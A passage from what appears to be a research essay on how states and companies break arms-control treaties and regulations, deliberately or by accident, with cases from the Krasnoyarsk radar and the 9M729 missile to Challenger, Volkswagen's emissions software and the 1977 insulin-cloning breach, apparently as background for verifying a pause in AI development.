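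One of the radar's two buildings was designed to be 270 feet tall, so Soviet officials could not hide the radar and instead lied about its purpose. US intelligence found it in July 1983, a year or two after construction began, and Soviet diplomats said it would track objects in space. In December 1986, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control admitted in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty (Katayev, 1986). Yet in July 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov still said it was designed to track "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

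The Soviet Union accused the United States of violations in return. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, an internal Soviet paper from November 1987, cites a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, far outside US territory. From 1985, Soviet officials had offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at Thule and at Fylingdales in England. The United States replied that it was only modernizing radars the treaty allowed it to keep.

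The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar completely. But President Reagan's advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify suspending a treaty, as Powell told him in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* (1988). The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had "directly and openly violated" the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

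Shevardnadze said the leadership had taken four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues don't believe him, because he had signed the 1987 paper on how to answer the American accusations. An admission of a breach can therefore include a false account of who knew about it.

### North Korea's nuclear program

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, every member except the five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea joined in 1985 under Soviet pressure. It should have had an inspection agreement in force within 18 months but held out until 1992, after the United States had decided to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

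Koch and colleagues say that North Korea violated the agreement immediately. Within a year, inspectors' measurements contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had produced. In 1994 North Korea promised the United States that it would comply in return for energy supplies and economic benefits. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States learned that North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, but they didn't stop the program.

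Iraq, another member of the treaty, did some of its secret work beside buildings that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors learned the program's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to the US account in Ford's review, Russia probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and first flew it in 2008. American officials privately raised concerns about the missile in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia later deployed several battalions of the missile.

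Russia was openly trying to end or change the treaty by 2004. It could have withdrawn lawfully with six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States from the same limits. Cheating secretly would let Russia exceed the limits while the United States still observed them, which is the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

The alleged method relied on an exception in the treaty that let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended the missile for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher at a shorter range. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range, though each might look lawful on its own.

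Russia denies all this and says that the missile's maximum range is 480 kilometers. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with armed drones, with target missiles used in defense tests, and with launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The United States rejected these charges and left the treaty in August 2019. About two weeks later it fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test gave some support to Russia's claim that such launchers could fire cruise missiles, though it didn't show that those in Romania had ever been set up to do so.

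The public evidence against Russia is weaker than in the other four cases, because it consists mostly of US intelligence conclusions and no Russian official has confessed. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) suggests that the radar decision may help explain the later missile decision. In both, Moscow may have put military convenience ahead of a limit that it expected Washington not to enforce strictly. This guess about motive is plausible, but it adds no evidence that the missile broke the treaty.

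### How long cheating stays hidden

The table gives approximate times, since the start of a secret program is itself often uncertain.

| Breach | Start | Exposure | Time between them | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German military work in the Soviet Union | From 1922 | December 1926 | About 4 years | Speech in the German parliament |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the convention took effect | 1979 (leak), 1989 (defector) | 4 years to suspicion, 14 to strong evidence | Accident, then defector |
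| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | 1 to 2 years | US intelligence |
| North Korean uranium enrichment | Probably the late 1990s | 2002 | Several years | US intelligence |
| 9M729 missile | First flight in 2008 | 2013 (privately), 2014 (publicly) | 5 to 6 years | US intelligence |

The radar was discovered soonest because it was enormous and stood in the open. A laboratory that makes weapons from bacteria looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological program secret for more than a decade. In Gan's example of an AI pause, a country has at most 12 months to detect a breakout. It is not clear that any of the five breaches in the table was discovered that fast. But Gan assumes dedicated inspectors, and these states mostly cheated where inspectors could not look. The biological convention had no inspections, those under the INF Treaty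 had ended, and the Versailles inspectors had no access to Lipetsk.

The states used a few methods repeatedly. North Korea and Iraq worked at sites they had not declared. Germany used a civilian airline as cover for military work, and the Soviet Union used a civilian medicine maker. Germany also worked abroad, where inspectors had no access and the treaty's wording only partly applied.

A state that relies on a disputed reading of the rules can keep defending its conduct after it is discovered. Once the Americans had photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union could no longer deny that it existed, but it argued for six years about what it was for. Ford describes a similar dispute over the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada give one another notice of large military exercises. The rules exempt exercises held without warning to the troops involved.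 Russia claimed this exemption for exercises involving as many as 100,000 troops, a claim Ford considers implausible. Rules that depend on an activity's purpose leave more room for this kind of argument than rules about things an outsider can count.

### Believing that the other side cheats too

People inside the Soviet biological weapons program believed they were catching up with the Americans. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said he had assumed the United States had a secret program until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found none. If Soviet leaders believed the same when they expanded their program, they acted partly out of fear, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections that could have corrected that belief.

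It is less clear whether the leaders believed that the enemy was doing the same work. Alibek's account is evidence of what a senior scientist thought, and a government has good reason to tell its scientists this because it makes them more willing to do the work. The violation would have been deliberate even if the leaders sincerely believed it.

Other states that cheated also pointed to their rivals' conduct. Germany complained that the Versailles Treaty had presented its disarmament as the first step towards everyone's, and that the other powers had not followed. The timing of a complaint can help to show whether a state was afraid or making an excuse. The Soviet Union offered to trade its Krasnoyarsk radar for the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales in 1985, two years after the Americans had caught it building Krasnoyarsk. If the American radars had been its reason for building Krasnoyarsk,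 it would have had cause to protest about them earlier. Timing is not conclusive, however, because a state that fears a rival may also keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources.

### How common is cheating?

Koch and colleagues conclude from their cases that authoritarian governments are especially prone to cheat, and that any government is more likely to break an agreement that others forced on it. They consider arms agreements that nobody violated "rare indeed", and they would replace the slogan "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust". McBride and Thierer similarly claim that nations cheat whenever their security is threatened, but Koch and colleagues give detailed examples.

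The examples can't show how often states cheat, because Koch and colleagues studied only agreements that somebody broke. They acknowledge that critics might call their sample skewed, and the same objection applies to the five cases described here. A study of agreements that states kept might find that many were also between hostile governments, or that some had also been imposed.

Russia broke one nuclear treaty while it complied with another, so hostility alone can't explain the breach. Ford, a severe critic of Moscow, calls the treaties on long-range nuclear weapons a success and finds that Russia consistently complied with them from the end of the Cold War to 2020. For much of that time, by his account, Russia was also developing and deploying the 9M729, the missile that violated the INF Treaty. Inspections may explain the difference, since New START, the strategic treaty then in force,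 had regular inspections and the INF Treaty no longer did. But New START's limits may also have suited Russia better, in which case inspections mattered less.

That compliance did not last. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance. Ford had already found that Moscow's compliance improved as the Cold War ended and worsened again as relations soured. This suggests that a rival that complies in a calm period may stop when relations get worse.

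Chayes and Chayes, in *On compliance*, start from the opposite presumption to Koch and colleagues. They hold that governments usually mean to keep their treaties, having negotiated them to serve their own interests. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording or a lack of capacity rather than a decision to cheat.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a treaty has 190 members and one cheats for ten years. Koch and colleagues would count one violated treaty, while a believer in general compliance would count 189 members that complied. The first count matters more when a single cheat can cause the danger, and the second is more useful for predicting what a particular member will do.

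In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow counts 16 states, apart from the five recognized nuclear powers, that have had active nuclear weapons programs since 1968. Nine of them belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for at least part of that time. The treaty had nearly 190 members by 2010, so about 95 percent never sought a bomb while they belonged to it. Of the nine members with programs, only North Korea got one.

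Yet most of those members did not want nuclear weapons or could not build them, so complying was easy. The 95 percent figure also depends on Kaplow's decision to count only weapons programs as violations. The treaty requires members to bring inspection agreements into force within 18 months, and in 1995 only 55 percent had one. Some had joined too recently for theirs to be due, but many were late, so breaches of this requirement were common, though mostly harmless.

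Kaplow's data partly support Koch and colleagues' claim about who cheats. On a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy, each step towards democracy is associated with about 40 percent lower odds of seeking nuclear weapons, after adjusting for wealth, recent wars and several other factors. But most autocracies in the treaty never had a weapons program, and Weimar Germany was a democracy when it began to evade the Versailles limits.

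### Does one state's cheating lead others to cheat?

Kaplow applies the logic of the assurance game to treaties with many members. Each state finds compliance worthwhile only if enough others comply, and how many is enough varies by state. A state with no enemies may tolerate many cheats, while a threatened one may tolerate almost none. News of violations can push a state's estimate of how many others comply below the level it requires.

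To test this, Kaplow examined NPT members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five recognized nuclear powers. For each year, he calculated how much the number of members seeking nuclear weapons had changed over the previous three years. An increase of one in this figure roughly doubled the odds that a given member was seeking them too. For most members, the odds were so low that doubling them made little difference. Among states at high risk of seeking nuclear weapons, a shift from a slight fall in the number of seekers to a slight rise was associated with an increase of about 25 percentage points in the probability that a state was seeking them.

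The effect was strong only when at least a quarter of the members had accepted substantial inspections. A state learns very little from the absence of reported violations if nobody is looking for them. Inspections therefore make it more reassuring when no violations are found, and more damaging when some are. On balance they still seem to help, because members were less likely to seek weapons in years when more of them had accepted inspections.

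The effect remained when Kaplow adjusted for rivals' weapons programs and then repeated the test with only violations outside a state's own region. This suggests that states weren't arming only because a neighbor or rival did. The effect was also stronger among the treaty's members than among non-members, which fits the idea that members were judging whether the treaty worked.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kaplow doesn't say that the main measure leaves a state's own program out of the count of violators. If the count includes it, a state that starts to cheat worsens the record meant to explain its cheating. The test with distant violations avoids this problem, so the problem can't account for the whole result, but the 25-point figure may be too high. The number of violators is also small, and a change in world politics could affect many states at once. Kaplow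 notes that no new country began a nuclear weapons program in the 1990s, after South Africa had given up its bombs and several other states had renounced theirs. The end of the Cold War may explain both the renunciations and the lack of new programs.

In *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) uses Japan to illustrate the argument. Japan reconsidered its refusal of nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964, and its officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could lead Japan to seek its own weapons. It ratified the NPT in 1976. It reviewed the question again in 1994 and 1995, during the treaty's most successful period, and decided against nuclear weapons, partly because of the harm a breakdown of the treaty would cause. Japan was also under American nuclear protection throughout, so other states' compliance alone can't explain its restraint.

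If violations do encourage more violations, a government that discovers one has a reason to keep it secret. Publicizing it may put pressure on the violator, but it also shows every other member that the rule is failing. The government is most tempted to stay silent when it sees little chance of reversing the violation.

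## How do competitors break restraints without meaning to?

Governments and companies also break rules that they are trying to keep. Chayes and Chayes list unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the years it can take to bring an industry or an arsenal into line as causes. Sociologists who study accidents have described how small errors can combine in a system whose parts depend closely on one another, and how people can get used to departing from their own procedures. Competition makes all of this worse, because it leaves less time for checking and rewards people who skip steps.

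### How haste multiplies small errors

Suppose a company has promised to keep its newest model disconnected from the internet during safety tests. Before each test, an engineer uses a checklist to confirm that the connection is off. The engineers are careful, but in 0.5 percent of tests one of them overlooks something and the model gets online. Each test has a 99.5 percent chance of going well, so the chance that 200 tests all go well is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37 percent. The company therefore has about a 63 percent chance of breaking its promise at least once.

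A rival then announces a launch date, and managers halve the time allowed for the checklist. If that doubles the failure rate to 1 percent per test, the chance of at least one breach in 200 tests rises to about 87 percent, even though nobody decided to break the promise.

More careful engineers would not solve the problem, because the company would need a failure rate of about one in 3,900 tests to get the chance of a breach down to 5 percent. A second check that catches all but 0.5 percent of the remaining faults would cut the rate to one in 40,000. But the second check takes time, which the company lacks in a race, and it helps much less if the same tired engineer does both.

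If five careful companies each run 200 tests, and each test has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to an accidental breach, the chance that at least one company breaks its promise is over 99 percent. A competitor that treats every breach as cheating will soon accuse a company that was trying to comply.

These figures assume that the failures are independent. Real errors often share a cause, such as a wrong setting that someone copies into every test. With the same average failure rate, shared causes make a company more likely to get through all 200 tests without a breach, but they also make a breach more likely to affect many tests at once.

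### Unclear rules and leaking bomb tests

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 let the United States and the Soviet Union continue testing nuclear weapons underground, as long as no test spread "radioactive debris" beyond the testing country's borders. Some American negotiators realized that underground tests would sometimes leak, but the two sides signed without discussing what counted as debris. The National Security Archive (2013), which published declassified papers on the dispute, found that the Soviet Union counted only radioactive particles as debris, while the United States counted gases too.

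The first dispute followed a Soviet test on 15 January 1965, after which American monitors collected debris in the Far East. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, suggested to the Soviet ambassador that the engineers might have misjudged the size of the explosion or how deep to bury the device. This gave Moscow an easy way to admit a mistake, but the ambassador denied that any debris had crossed the border.

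American tests also leaked. On 18 December 1970, a test in Nevada named Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it. In *Venting from AEC Nuclear Test of December 18, 1970 (BANEBERRY)*, the US arms control official Keeny wrote that investigators suspected unusual geology or an unexpectedly powerful explosion, and that Canada did not regard the leak as a treaty violation. The United States stopped underground testing for six months and put much more effort into containing later tests.

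The Soviet Union faced less public pressure and, according to the National Security Archive, spent no major resources on reducing its leaks. An American official counted six leaks in the year before December 1971. After several large Soviet tests in autumn 1973, the State Department concluded that Moscow should have known it was a "virtual certainty" that at least some radioactive gas would leave Soviet territory. If the Americans were right, the leaks were hardly accidents. But the Soviets interpreted the treaty to mean that gas crossing a border was not in itself a violation.

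In 1967 American diplomats proposed talks to reconcile the two readings. The Soviet government said it would consider the idea, but asked the United States to stop raising the incidents, saying others could use them to undermine the treaty. Both governments mostly kept quiet, under what one American official called a "gentlemen's agreement". Both wanted to keep testing, so neither had much reason to seek a clear rule that might have stopped its larger tests.

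The dispute was still open in 1987, when the United States publicly called a leak from a Soviet nuclear test a treaty violation, according to *Soviet N-test attacked*. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Soviet newspaper Pravda similarly accused the United States of "flagrant violation" through its own tests.

A competitor in a hurry has a reason to adopt the convenient reading of an unclear rule, because asking for a ruling takes time and the answer may be no. Arms control treaties have become more detailed. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was two or three pages long, while the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was the size of a telephone book. But more precise drafting helps only up to a point because, as Chayes and Chayes point out, detailed rules create loopholes of their own.

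Negotiators can also allow for error when they set a limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. American advisers had warned that an explosion could be as much as 25 percent larger than its designers intended. A government that designs its largest test for 120 kilotons would stay within the limit even with an error that large. One that designs for 150 kilotons risks exceeding the limit even if it means to comply.

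### Submarine rules that crews could not follow

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning. Before sinking a merchant ship, it had to give a warning and get the crew to safety. Submarines could rarely do this because they depended on hiding and had no room for a captured crew. Once they surfaced, even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink them.

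*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how German submarines followed the rules against sinking merchant ships without warning at the start of the First World War. Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. It also blockaded Germany, which retaliated in 1915 by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. Germany then alternated between attacks and restraint until it declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

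Britain proposed a ban on submarines at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, but France and other countries refused. Governments instead reaffirmed the old rules for attacking merchant ships in 1930 and 1936, although the First World War had shown that submarine crews could not follow them safely. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and ships that spotted a submarine could now report its position to British warships by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on some merchant ships. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy abandoned the rules and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

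Most of these breaches were deliberate. A captain with no room for a ship's crew could have let the ship go, and governments eventually ordered the attacks. The difficulty of complying helps explain those orders, since a submarine that obeyed the rules was in great danger and of little use against enemy trade. Britain's countermeasures also made it harder for Germany to comply, so a competitor's ability to keep a rule can depend on what its rival does. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could have agreed to use submarines only against warships, a rule that crews could have followed.

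The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, provides a clearer case of members breaking a rule because they could not follow it. Four years after countries signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Chayes and Chayes write that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. These countries had little to gain by hiding the figures, and a penalty would not have helped them collect the data.

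A better rule can sometimes remove the need for care. For decades, international limits on how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea worked poorly because captains were hard to monitor in mid-ocean. In 1978 regulators began to require new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so it never mixed with oil. Shipowners had to pay for the tanks, but inspectors could easily check for them, and compliance came close to 100 percent.

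### The bombs that fell on London

When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Polish cities heavily. It was more careful with Britain, which could bomb German cities in return. In the summer of 1940, Hitler limited his pilots to military targets and related industry.

On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain responded by bombing Berlin. Hitler publicly threatened to "eradicate" British cities, and Germany began the months of raids on London known as the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use the episode to argue that rules are harder to maintain when people can easily break them by accident.

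Historians disagree about how much the German bombers' mistake over London mattered, and the chronology in Scharre and Lamberth gives some support to those who doubt its importance. Britain had already begun bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities after Germany bombed Rotterdam in May. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths in Rotterdam, about thirty times the true number. British bombs were so inaccurate that the raids hit cities indiscriminately. Restraint had therefore been weakening for months before any German bomber got lost over London.

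The mistake also did not force anyone to retaliate. British leaders chose to bomb Berlin, and Hitler, who alone could order "terror attacks" in reprisal, chose to bomb London. Both sides were flying night raids with poor navigation, so even if those crews had found their targets, others would probably have hit a city center before long. The error may have determined when the raids on the two capitals began, but it is weak evidence that they would not have happened without it.

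Neither country used poison gas against the other, although both could have. "No gas" was a simpler rule than one that allowed some bombing and forbade the rest, and it was harder to break by accident. Governments could keep gas in central stores, whereas thousands of airmen had to apply the bombing rule at night over unfamiliar ground. An enemy could reasonably treat any use of gas as a decision by the other side's leaders, but a stray bomb was much harder to interpret.

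Misinterpretation is more dangerous because an accidental breach can lead to deliberate ones. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

### When small errors combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for disasters caused by the structure of a system rather than by one serious mistake. They occur in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. Each error may be minor, and the person who makes one may never learn of the others. Perrow called these accidents normal because such systems are bound to have them from time to time.

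NASA's preparations for shuttle flights in the mid-1980s show how a demanding schedule tightens the coupling between tasks. NASA had promised cheap, routine flights, and the US government wanted NASA's prices to compete with those of foreign launchers. The agency flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. The presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 concluded that even nine missions a year had strained the agency's capabilities.

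Many steps in preparing a flight had to happen in order, so a late change forced people to repeat earlier work and delayed everyone after them. When one customer asked to postpone a satellite launch, NASA had to make major changes to the cargo of four flights. Astronaut training came last, so earlier delays shortened it. By January 1986 NASA expected later crews to have much less training time than they needed, and extra staff could not recover the lost time.

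Overwork also caused errors. Some contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, a launch attempt ran into a serious problem with the shuttle's liquid oxygen supply less than five minutes before the planned liftoff. The commission reported that fatigue and shift work were major contributing factors.

A competitor can avoid some accidental violations by leaving slack in its schedule, such as spare days between a test and a launch. But slack looks like waste when nothing goes wrong, and a company racing a rival to market will be tempted to cut it first.

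### How departures become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had known about problems with the O-rings since the late 1970s. They tried several fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA therefore came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the launch, engineers warned that the weather was too cold for the seals, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

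The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Space shuttle engineers found damage that the original design did not allow for, studied it, and decided that the shuttle was safe to fly. The next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so the standard kept slipping without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure.

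This resembles rule revision, but NASA's standard shifted so gradually that even the people applying it did not notice how much it had changed, and outsiders had no chance to object.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Before the Challenger disaster, 24 shuttle flights had succeeded. Even if each flight had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance that all 24 would succeed. The company in the invented example could be misled in the same way. Engineers who rush the checklist and double the failure rate still have a 61 percent chance of passing their first 50 tests. If they do, they may well think the full checklist was a waste of time, and a manager who compares teams by speed will promote the ones who shortened it.

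Besides schedule pressure, Vaughan blamed the division of knowledge among separate groups and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005). Slowing down would not by itself fix the last two problems. NASA also left its safety staff out of important decisions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, in which NASA managers and the booster manufacturer discussed whether to fly.

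The same process contributed to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). NASA had grown used to pieces of foam hitting the shuttle's wing during launch. This suggests an organization can relapse even after a famous disaster. However, Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of the official report on Columbia, so this is not an independent test of her theory.

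### When is an accident reckless?

Recklessness is better judged by what the leaders knew about the risk their schedule added, and whether they could reasonably have avoided it, than by whether they accepted a known risk. Every large operator accepts some known risk, since anyone who uses a safeguard 200 times knows it may fail. The company in the example had a 63 percent chance of breaking its promise even before anyone hurried.

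Suppose the head of testing warns the executives that halving the time for the checklist will double the failures, and they do it anyway. On average, 200 tests will now produce two failures instead of one. When a failure occurs, there is about an even chance that it would have happened on the old schedule too. The company can therefore truthfully say that nobody can prove haste caused that particular failure. But the executives were still reckless, since they approved the schedule despite the warning.

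It is harder to judge people who have gradually come to believe that a risk is acceptable. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center responsible for the shuttle's boosters, the presidential commission decided that the center's officials had known of the hazard and failed to prevent a predictable accident, which is close to a finding of recklessness. Vaughan disagreed, writing in a passage quoted on Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that no one was "playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and earlier successes had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

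Both accounts may be partly right, because they can apply to different people. The engineers who accepted damaged seals may have made an honest error. The officials who set the flight rate had less excuse, since the Presidential Commission found that they did not base it on available staff and equipment or lower it when these fell short. A company could be in the same position if its executives set a launch date that its testers could meet only by making mistakes.

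A test based only on what people knew also favors an organization that explains away the warnings it receives over one that records them honestly. A negligence standard, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, reduces this advantage.

Outsiders can learn more from what a competitor does after its first failure than from the failure itself. The United States stopped nuclear testing for six months after its Baneberry test leaked, which suggests that it had not expected the leak and did not want another. The Soviet Union kept conducting large tests that leaked. By the autumn of 1973, American diplomats had been complaining to Moscow for more than eight years, so Soviet officials could no longer plausibly claim to be surprised when radioactive gas crossed the border, though they could still claim that gas didn't count as a violation.

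## What do violations in regulated industries show?

Violations in regulated industries often leave better evidence of what people knew and when, because a court can order a company to hand over its letters and laboratory notes but could not order the Soviet government to do the same. Volkswagen wrote software to cheat an emissions test. A university laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA before its regulator had cleared it. Factories in China apparently made a banned chemical, and Boeing misled its regulator about an aircraft it had built to compete with a rival's.

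### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, which are polluting gases. The company wanted to market the cars as "clean diesel". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people involved realized that they couldn't design an engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test.

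The standard American emissions test runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this sequence and ran the emission controls fully during the test. On the road, the software reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, in model years 2009 to 2016.

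Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the change in customers' existing cars and presented it as an improvement.

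In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some Volkswagen cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked the company why. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave the regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves.

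In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. Fortune (2017) reported that the company's lawyer told the court it was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts". Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to $15.7 billion in settlements the year before. Together, the penalties and settlements come to about $34,000 for each car.

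A penalty that large should have made cheating a bad bet. Suppose cheating earned the company an extra $3,000 per car. The company would then lose money on average if the chance of paying $34,000 was above about 9 percent. The people who chose to cheat in 2006 may have thought discovery was less likely than that, or expected a much smaller penalty.

They may also have expected others to bear the penalty. A fine on the company does little to deter a manager who expects to have changed jobs by the time it is imposed. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees, and alleged that the head of engine development let the project go ahead knowing that the cars could pass only by cheating. He left that job in March 2011, three years before the road test results were published.

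### The race to clone the insulin gene

In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. They feared that altered bacteria might spread harmful genes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, issued safety guidelines for the work it paid for. The guidelines allowed scientists to put a mammal's gene into bacteria only with a vector, a carrier molecule, that the NIH had certified.

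Several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin for people with diabetes. The most convenient vector, pBR322, came from the University of California, San Francisco. In mid-January 1977 an NIH committee approved it provisionally, but the agency's director still had to certify it.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan reconstructed what happened next. A UCSF scientist phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich took "approved" to mean that he could begin. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, made the same mistake with the gene for growth hormone. The NIH office that handled the rules admitted that it was "desperately understaffed", and laboratories often learned of even formal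 decisions by phone. At this stage the violation looks accidental, though the misunderstanding was also convenient.

On 4 February the researchers learned at a meeting that nobody had certified the vector. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had, which turned an accidental violation into a deliberate one. By 2 March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene. The university's safety committee later found "no satisfactory explanation" for the continued work.

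William Rutter, who headed the department, phoned an NIH deputy director in mid-March. He later testified that he had meant to convey what had happened without creating a need for formal disclosure. By the researchers' account, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and cloned the gene again with a different vector, which the NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the success on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

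Nicholas Wade, a reporter for the journal *Science*, revealed the violation on 30 September. Scientists in the field then began to ask how the group had worked so quickly under such strict rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). A Harvard group was taking considerably longer to do similar experiments.

At a Senate hearing that November, the chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, asked when the researchers had discovered their mistake and why they had been so slow to act on it. He also asked why the university's safety committee had learned of it so late, and why the NIH had needed a reporter to uncover it. Rutter testified that commercial interests had played no part and that the university's patent application did not depend on the forbidden work. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

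Much more came out in the 1990s, when the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents and had to produce its files. The trial judge found in 1995 that the researchers had knowingly kept using the vector or its products, and that the DNA sequences they published as coming from the second vector had come from the first. In March 1977 Rutter and Goodman had exchanged identical registered letters recording that they were keeping the purified DNA. Goodman's notes of a call that month to Genentech, a biotechnology company, include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate.

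Part of this finding rests on testimony from Walter Gilbert, who had led the competing Harvard group. But Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matching sequences was very unlikely to have arisen twice by chance. The dates are also consistent with the finding, because the first cloning took about six weeks and Rutter submitted the paper three weeks after the NIH certified the second vector, though a team usually works faster the second time.

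The university won part of its appeal when Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed the ruling that the researchers' conduct made the patents unenforceable. He held that a patent examiner would not have cared about the NIH guidelines, and called it "unfounded speculation" that the university might have lost its priority by obeying them. Whether the researchers knew they were breaking the rules is a separate question.

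The laboratory gained less than it had hoped. In September 1978 Genentech and a collaborator announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria, while Goodman and Rutter's group still couldn't get bacteria to express its gene, as The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported. The forbidden vector turned out to be safer than the alternatives, and the NIH certified it in July 1977.

The researchers' silence may have helped other scientists too. In the spring of 1977 Congress was considering much stricter laws on recombinant DNA, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of a violation might have persuaded Congress to pass them. Competitors who hope to avoid regulation can therefore share an interest in keeping one another's violations quiet.

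### A banned chemical in the air

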